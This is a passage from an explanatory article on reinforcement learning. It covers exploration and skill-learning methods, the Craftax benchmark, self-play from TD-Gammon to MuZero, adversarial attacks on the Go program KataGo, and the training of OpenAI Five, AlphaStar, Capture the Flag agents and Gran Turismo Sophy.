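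Critics objected that neither other agents nor robots have saved games to return to. A saved route is also only a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. Go-Explore addresses this second problem in its second phase, where a neural network learns from the saved routes while playing a version of the game with some randomness. The scores above come from that network, which plays without restoring saved games, but the first phase still needs them to find the routes.

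The 2021 version in *Nature*, *First return, then explore*, includes an agent that never restores a saved game. Its policy takes a cell as a goal and learns to reach it by playing. This agent averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!. That is a good answer to the complaint about resetting, but the agent still relied on human knowledge of the games, because people had defined its cells by position, room and keys.

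### Learning skills without a task

The agents so far had a game to win, even if its rewards were rare. Other agents train without any reward from the environment, and their task is chosen later.

One such method is DIAYN, short for *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018). At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the number. The agent's reward is

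r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number and p is the probability of drawing it. With 50 equally likely skills, p is 0.02. A state that reveals nothing leaves q at 0.02 and gives a reward of 0. A state from which the discriminator is 90% sure of the right answer gives log(0.9/0.02), or about 3.8. To score well, each skill has to lead to states that the other skills avoid.

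Simulated robots trained this way learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. On several standard benchmarks, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward. A person can watch the skills and pick one, or score each with a task reward and continue training the best one. Another option is to train a second policy that selects which skill to use and when.

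The formula doesn't require useful behaviour, though, and an agent could satisfy it by standing in 50 distinctive poses. When the researchers wanted a four-legged robot to learn to move around, they gave the discriminator only the position of the robot's body, so that each skill had to take the robot somewhere different. This hint is small, but it comes from a person who already knows what the skills are for.

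### Reaching any goal on command

Self-supervised goal reaching gives that person a more direct way to choose. The agent receives a goal, such as a position to reach, and learns from its own attempts. Contrastive reinforcement learning pairs a state and action with a later state from the same attempt. It trains networks to assign high similarity to these pairs and low similarity to pairs from different attempts. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high similarity to the goal. Even a failed attempt is useful, because it shows how to reach wherever the agent ended up.

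*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used up to 1,024 layers in these networks, where most reinforcement learning had used two to five. On simulated tasks of moving a body or handling objects, with no rewards or demonstrations, the added depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50. A simulated humanoid threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers but walked upright with 16.

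An agent like this is easy to direct as long as a person can describe the goal and the agent has learned to reach it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) measured an agent's success rate on each goal in Craftax-Classic, a game about gathering materials and making tools. After a billion steps, the agent succeeded every time when told to collect a piece of wood or stone, 91% of the time when told to make a stone pickaxe, and 0% of the time when told to make an iron pickaxe.

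### From 18% to 71% in Craftax

The full version of Craftax (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a good test of how far learning from scratch has come on long tasks. It combines the survival game Crafter with elements of the dungeon game NetHack. The player gathers food and materials, makes weapons and armour, and descends through nine floors, numbered 0 to 8, to a final boss. Every episode takes place in a new world and can last 100,000 steps. The game runs on graphics cards, 169 times as fast as Crafter, which makes training for billions of steps practical.

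People have broken the task in Craftax into 67 achievements, much as they did with milestone rewards in Minecraft. Each achievement gives a reward the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode, and the maximum total reward is 226. Random play still misses most of them. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps, and it never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. It often made a wooden pickaxe, but it placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%.

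Existing exploration methods made no real progress when the benchmark came out, and in November 2025 the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025). As of February 2026, no known trained agent had got past the first four levels, according to *CODE-SHARP* (2026). Novelty bonuses had not helped as much as they had in Montezuma's Revenge. In a comparison over a billion steps, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) found that RND did worse without an extra bonus for varying its actions. A version of PPO with neither this bonus nor a novelty bonus was competitive with agents that had them.

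In September 2026, Cornelisse reported an agent that reaches a return of 162 in an episode, or 71% of the maximum. The agent makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to level 6, the fire realm. It started from random weights and trained with PPO for 20 billion steps. Its network has 14 million parameters and includes an LSTM, which gives the agent a memory by carrying information from one step to the next.

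Part of the explanation is that the achievements form a chain. The untrained agent can't make iron tools by accident, but it can collect wood. Once it has learned to do that reliably, it is likely to make a wooden pickaxe by accident, which puts stone within reach. Cornelisse calls this reachability. A return of 162 requires many such links, and the agent has far more time to find them in 20 billion steps than in the usual test's one billion.

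But more steps don't help if learning has stopped, and PPO often gets stuck. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues studied a baseline that stopped improving after five billion steps. When they ran many more copies of the environment at once, so that each update drew on more experience, the agent kept improving long after that point. Their agent was different from Cornelisse's, but the result shows that how researchers scale up training can matter as much as how long they train.

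Memory alone probably doesn't explain the jump, since the PPO baseline in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) had a memory of 128 steps and reached only 18.4%. Long training alone doesn't guarantee that an agent reaches the last achievements in the chain either. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a PPO agent trained for 10 billion steps in the smaller Craftax-Classic unlocked almost every achievement in each episode but collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes. Cornelisse's result most plausibly came from long training combined with a network and settings that let the agent keep learning, though the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

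A program that doesn't learn from scratch has gone deeper into the game. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had AI coding agents write and revise a policy as computer code. These agents could read the game's source code and restart the game from saved states. When they received only the results of whole episodes, the program reached the last floor in 0.29% of 2,048 new worlds. More detailed feedback, such as how often the program got from each floor to the next and what happened after a given saved state, raised this to 50%. After further refinement, the program beat the final boss in 28% of worlds.

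The coding agents also struggled when success was rare. In one control experiment, Gallego gave an agent the most advanced feedback from the start but no working policy to improve. The feedback scored each change by whether the program then reached the last floor. The agent proposed 31 changes and could not accept any of them, because no run reached it.

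## How did programs become superhuman at board games from wins and losses alone?

In Go and chess the reward comes only at the end of the game, but it is easier to reach than the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. Even two players who move at random finish their game of Go, and one of them wins, so a beginner gets a result to learn from every time. A program that plays both sides also has an opponent of its own strength. This method, called self-play, produced a backgammon program close to the best humans in the early 1990s and a Go program far above them in 2017.

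### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network takes a position and estimates each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon, which counts double. After each roll, the program scores every legal move and plays the one with the best expected result for the side whose turn it is. The network's weights were random at first, so early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people.

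The learning rule extends the temporal-difference update from the corridor example:

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the network's estimate after move t, α is the learning rate, and ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights w that would raise the estimate for an earlier position k. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. With λ = 0.5, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter. Some of the result's effect therefore reaches every position in the game at once, whereas in the corridor the reward's effect moved back only one cell per walk.

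The network played 200,000 games against itself, receiving only the number of checkers at each location, and became about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade, and the resulting program beat every earlier one. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

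Backgammon may have been unusually well suited to learning from wins and losses alone. The dice lead to varied positions even if both sides always play the move that looks best, so the program explores without having to choose moves that look worse. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that two programs that learned Go by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

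### From AlphaGo to MuZero

A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, so a program can't examine every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo used a policy network to narrow the choice of moves and a value network to evaluate positions. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. The value network learned to predict who would win. A tree search combined both networks with rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end.

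DeepMind's later programs needed less and less of this help. The table lists what people supplied to each one.

| Program | Human games | Hand-made features | Settings for a single game | Rules for looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2018) | No | No | Very few | Yes |
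| MuZero (2020) | No | No | A few | No |

TD-Gammon had already learned without human games, so AlphaGo's use of them was a step back. AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor handcrafted features, but it still relied on facts about Go. For example, rotating or reflecting the board produces an equivalent position, so the network could learn from eight versions of each position.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

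AlphaGo Zero has one network, which starts with random weights. Training repeats these steps:

1. The network receives the current position, the seven before it, and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points on the board, plus passing) and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to try out 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It produces a count of how often it tried each move.
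3. The program turns the counts into probabilities, π, and chooses a move. For the first 30 moves it draws at random from π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the move with the highest count.
4. At the end of the game, the program labels every position with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
5. Training moves the network's probabilities towards π and its value towards z, using positions from the latest 500,000 games. A new version takes over the self-play only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

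Because the search looks ahead, its move probabilities, π, are usually a better guide than the network's own. Once the network has learned to imitate π, the next search starts from better suggestions and can improve on those too. The results of real games keep the loop from relying only on its own estimates.

### One selection, worked by hand

Each continuation starts from the current position. At every step, the search follows the move with the highest score:

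Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average value of the positions it led to. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P or a low N, and the constant c scales it.

Suppose the search has tried three moves 25 times in total, and c is 1. The square root is then 5.

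| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 5/17 = 0.147 | 0.347 |
| B | 0.3 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 5/8 = 0.188 | 0.288 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 5/3 = 0.333 | 0.383 |

The search picks C because it has tried C only twice, even though the network and the results so far both rank C last. It continues down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated, and the network estimates that position's value. If the value is −0.4 for the player choosing among A, B and C, the average for C falls to (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.4)/3 = −0.1. C's score drops to 0.155, and the search goes back to A. If the value is 0.6, C's score rises to 0.488, and the search tries C again.

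Say the value was −0.4 and the search stopped there. The counts of 16, 7 and 3 give π = (0.62, 0.27, 0.12), while the network had suggested (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Training reduces this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the value v. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities p are from π. It is 0.94 here and would fall to 0.90 if p matched π exactly. The last term, with k = 0.0001, keeps the weights θ small so that the network doesn't fit its training games too closely.

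### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

The first version trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken the program that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0. Training took only three days because many games ran in parallel. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, playing all 4.9 million one after another would take about 12 years.

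A second version, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it against earlier versions on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 176 graphics cards | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
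| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not given | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's final network was weaker than AlphaGo Fan. Search added more than 2,000 Elo points even after training. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which implies about 87 wins in 100 games. It won their match 89 to 11.

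To see what self-play contributed, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better (54% against 49%), but the self-play network better predicted who would win the professionals' games. Combined with search, the self-play network beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting from random play.

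This shows that imitation alone is worse than self-play, not that human games are useless as a starting point. AlphaGo Master started from human games and reached a rating close to AlphaGo Zero's with nearly the same algorithm. The network design also accounts for much of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee. In a separate test on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

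### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections, which don't work in chess, and allowed for draws. It kept updating a single network instead of requiring each new version to beat the last. Apart from how boards and moves were encoded, the main setting that differed between games was the amount of random noise in the search.

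AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training. The full chess run took nine hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games, which would have taken about five years on a single TPU.

In the first match, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. Critics objected that a fixed minute per move and other settings had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match at tournament-style time limits, reported in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a leading shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

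In the first match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Stockfish scored positions with a fast formula written by people. AlphaZero's network was slower but better at choosing which moves to examine.

The same learning method works for different board games, but each game needs its own training run, as each Atari game did for DQN. Plaat points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

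### MuZero and the learned model

AlphaZero could look ahead only because people had programmed the rules into its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which looks ahead with a model that it learns. The final version of the paper came out in *Nature* in 2020. The model has three parts:

- The representation function turns the observation, such as a board or several Atari screens, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
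- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

To consider a move and a reply, MuZero applies the dynamics function twice and then the prediction function, without ever working out what the board would look like. Training starts from a recorded position and runs the model through the next five recorded actions. At each step, it moves the predicted reward towards the actual reward, the predicted value towards the later result, and the predicted move probabilities towards those from the search.

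The loss doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board or the screen, unlike in Dreamer, whose model learns to reconstruct images. The hidden state can leave out a cloud that drifts across an Atari screen without affecting play. But it may also leave out details that would matter if the reward changed.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median human-normalised score across the 57 standard Atari games was about 2,040% after 20 billion frames, a record at the time. It still scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, as DQN had.

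DeepMind removed the rules of the games only from MuZero's search. During training, a real simulator still applied the rules, listed the legal moves in the current position and determined who had won.

### Human ideas inside the network, and some new ones

Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it played like a beginner who tries to capture everything. After 19 hours, its play took account of territory and the safety of groups. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played new ones more often. But it was slow to learn ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

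In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues scored many chess positions on ideas that players use, such as king safety and the balance of material. They then tested whether a linear formula could recover each score from the activity of the network's units. It could for many of the ideas, and it became more accurate as AlphaZero trained. This shows that the network carries the information, but not that it uses the ideas as a player would.

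AlphaZero tried many opening moves early in training and then narrowed them down, whereas people began with a few favourites, mainly moving the king's pawn two squares, and added variety over the centuries.

In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't have yet. They searched the network's activity for patterns that separated AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and if examples of it helped a weaker network choose AlphaZero's moves. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's answers. All four did better on the new positions they tried next. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers, so it can't show how much of the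 gain came from the new ideas.

### Why board games suit the method

In a board game, designers can reward winning itself, so they don't need a formula that approximates the goal. Training on that reward can still produce play that looks strange to people. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50, so AlphaGo often gave up points to make a win safer.

The simulator is also perfect. A program knows exactly what position would follow a move, and it can try the move and take it back thousands of times, unlike a robot, which can't undo a fall.

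Self-play also keeps the opponent at about the program's own level. A beginner program that plays only champions gets −1 every game, whatever it does, so it learns almost nothing from the results. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half its games, and its opponent gets stronger as it improves, so no one has to design a series of opponents.

But an opponent that is a copy of the learner has the same blind spots. In idealised forms of self-play, the strategies converge on one that no opponent can exploit. Real programs, however, visit only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and they don't learn to answer a kind of attack that neither side ever plays.

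### Beating superhuman Go programs by playing badly

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, with some hand-made features, including one that marks ladders, added back to speed up training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network in its search to predict the replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo because a random player would have lost every game against the latest one.

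The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computation. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained on, a few stray enemy stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, so these wins depend heavily on the scoring rules.

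Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary. This one led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations, called visits, per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

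The adversary isn't good at Go. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A single strength rating such as Elo can't represent this circle.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. People have used the same attack against several other top programs, so the weakness isn't particular to KataGo.

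### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The existing adversary almost stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions. A new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, in 27% at 65,536. After the developers added its positions to the training, another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recover because of the rule against repeating positions. This attack won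 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

They next ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. The defence had therefore made attacks trained with little computation much less effective against deep search.

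The last defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small patches of the board, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With deep search, the program played at about the level of top professionals, yet an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

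The cyclic attacks look much alike to people, who can usually defend against all of them after learning to stop one. The programs learned to stop the versions they had trained on without learning a general defense. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and habits gives a program little reason to explore such positions. They haven't shown this, and they don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. Training against a varied population of opponents, as in the StarCraft II league, might also help.

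*ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing transformer and convolutional layers substantially lowered the cyclic attack's average success rate from 70%. But this was a test against the existing adversary, and KataGo's first defence also did well until the adversary trained again. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026. Its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but have not announced any test against newly trained adversaries.

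KataGo is far ahead of human professionals in ordinary play. In July 2026, it lost 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but he had a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Experts had still expected him to lose, because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals with the same head start. In the deciding game, he had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He avoided fights, built up secure territory and won by 11.5 points.

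## What did it take to beat professionals at Dota 2, StarCraft II and Gran Turismo?

In many video games, players see only part of what is happening and have to act while the game continues, whereas a Go player sees the whole board and can think before each move. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base, and each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A match lasts about 45 minutes, so an agent that acts 7.5 times a second makes about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. At each step, it chooses among thousands of possible actions. In StarCraft II, where each player runs an economy and commands up to hundreds of units, an agent chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

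Unlike AlphaZero, the agents in this section don't search during play, so their networks have to choose good actions directly.

### Policy gradients and PPO

DQN estimates what each action is worth and takes the best one. A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of the actions instead. The agent plays for a while, drawing its actions at random from the current probabilities. For each action, the program then calculates the advantage A, which is how much better things turned out than the value function had predicted. If the prediction was 2 and the return came to 2.6, the advantage is 0.6. The basic update to the network's weights θ is

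θ ← θ + η A ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage therefore raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. Luck and other players also affect the result, so a single advantage says little, but over millions of steps much of this noise averages out.

A large update can ruin a policy, because the data came from the old version and may say little about a very different one. PPO, which also trained the RND and Craftax agents, limits the change. If w is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

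min( wA, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability beyond 0.12 brings no further gain. If its advantage is negative, there is no gain from going below 0.08.

### The reward in OpenAI Five

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI used PPO to train an agent called OpenAI Five by self-play. A win comes too late to show which of 20,000 decisions helped, so they wrote a shaped reward based on what players generally consider good. These are some of its 21 terms:

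| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. Every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play, so a barracks is worth more than winning at the start of a match but only 6 × 0.6⁴, or 0.78, after 40 minutes. Without this rule, the late game would dominate training, because heroes become far more powerful and collect rewards faster. The program also subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so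 a hero gains nothing when both sides do equally well.

Five copies of one network control the five heroes. A number called team spirit, τ, determines how much they share:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one hero collects 500 gold, which gives a reward of 3, and the others get nothing, so the average is 0.6. With τ = 0.3, the hero receives 2.28 and each teammate 0.18. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.6. Training began with τ at 0.3, so that heroes got clear feedback on their own actions, and ended with τ at 1.

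The shaped reward was loosely modelled on a kind that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof doesn't cover this version. A team member found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned values to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which suggests that it didn't fully reflect the chance of winning and would explain why training hadn't produced the improvement.

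In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses. The agent learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written program that can defeat beginners. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 254 for the version that later played the world champions. On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. So the agent could learn to play without the shaped reward, but the experiment was too small to show whether rewarding only wins and losses could produce a champion.

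### Ten months of training

OpenAI Five trained between June 2018 and April 2019. At the peak of training, 1,536 graphics cards updated the network, and each update used about three million steps. The agent played its current self in 80% of its games and older versions in the rest, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat them.

Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game during these months, and OpenAI kept adding observations and actions. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken too long, so the team modified the trained network more than 20 times, a process they called surgery. When they added an input, for example, they set its weights to zero, so that the network at first behaved exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the new input.

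OpenAI later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game and code. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and the new agent beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of their games. Surgery had saved time while the game and code were changing, but the agent it produced stopped improving at a lower level of skill.

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional players at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That total includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

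### AlphaStar: human replays, then a league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, mainly on a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. This reward matches the goal of winning but is hard to learn from. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft effective.

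Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore started with imitation in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. That alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then improved it, while a penalty kept its action probabilities close to those of the imitation network. In some games, the agent also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

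The team tested these uses of human data in shorter training runs on one map, with the same race (one of the game's three factions) on both sides:

| Human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

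A bot that never acts scores 0 on this scale. Without human data, the agent stayed below the game's own "very easy" bot, which scores 418. When training started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points until the penalty kept the agent near human play. These short runs don't prove that learning StarCraft from scratch is impossible. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without replays, but its hand-written reward gave it far more frequent feedback.

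Self-play can also make an agent cycle through strategies without improving, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. To avoid this, AlphaStar's main agents also played saved versions from earlier in training, usually choosing each with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the main agent's win rate against it. With p = 1 and win rates of 90%, 50% and 20% against three opponents, the main agent would play them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games.

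The saved versions belonged to a league that also included "exploiters". Some exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, much as the adversaries did against KataGo. But here the main agents kept training and could learn to defend themselves. Other exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league. In the short tests, adding the first group raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding the second raised it to 1,824. The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 players.

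AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's public server. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, which placed it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project, had a rating of about 6,336, so AlphaStar was close to professional level but not clearly beyond it. An earlier version had beaten Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. But that version could see more of the map at once and act more often, and Wünsch wasn't playing his usual race. A prototype with a restricted view then lost to Komincz. Opponents in the anonymous games had no chance to study AlphaStar, so the results don't show how well it would do against players who had studied it.

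### Capture the Flag: evolving the reward

DeepMind tried another way of dealing with late rewards in Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams compete for five minutes to carry off each other's flag, on a new map each time. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 agents together, each with its own internal reward. People supplied 13 scoring events, such as capturing a flag or tagging an opponent (which sends that player back to base), and training determined how much each should be worth.

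Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect its internal reward. From time to time, the program compared two agents by their estimated chance of winning. If one agent's chance was too low, it copied the other's network, reward weights and learning settings, and the program then raised or lowered some of the copied values by 20%. Match results therefore determined which reward weights were kept. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag had a large weight. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

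An agent trained by self-play on match results alone learned nothing. An agent trained on the game's standard points improved but stayed below strong human players, while the agents with evolved rewards surpassed them. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. After practising against a fixed pair of agents for 12 hours, two professional games testers still won only 25% of games on changing maps. But on a single complex map, they learned to win consistently after six hours by studying the routes the agents usually took and avoiding them.

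### Gran Turismo Sophy: speed and etiquette

In a racing game, the agent gets useful feedback almost immediately. Sony AI's agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, was rewarded for each metre it advanced along the track and penalised for leaving it, hitting walls or letting its tyres slip. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. But Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, found that this reward didn't teach the agent to win races, because it could follow a fast opponent safely and still collect plenty of reward. They added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground, so that the agent couldn't build up reward by repeatedly passing the same car.

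Racing also has rules of sportsmanship, which human stewards enforce. Some contact is acceptable, and who deserves a penalty depends on the circumstances. The agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. The team tried to write penalties that assigned blame, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The final reward penalised every collision, whoever caused it, with an extra penalty for hitting a car from behind. That extra penalty grew with the square of the difference in speed, so doubling the difference quadrupled the penalty.

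On the fastest track, raising the general penalty made the agent timid, so the team instead added a separate penalty for collisions they considered unsporting, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. A committee then chose among the trained versions, partly by how well they behaved.

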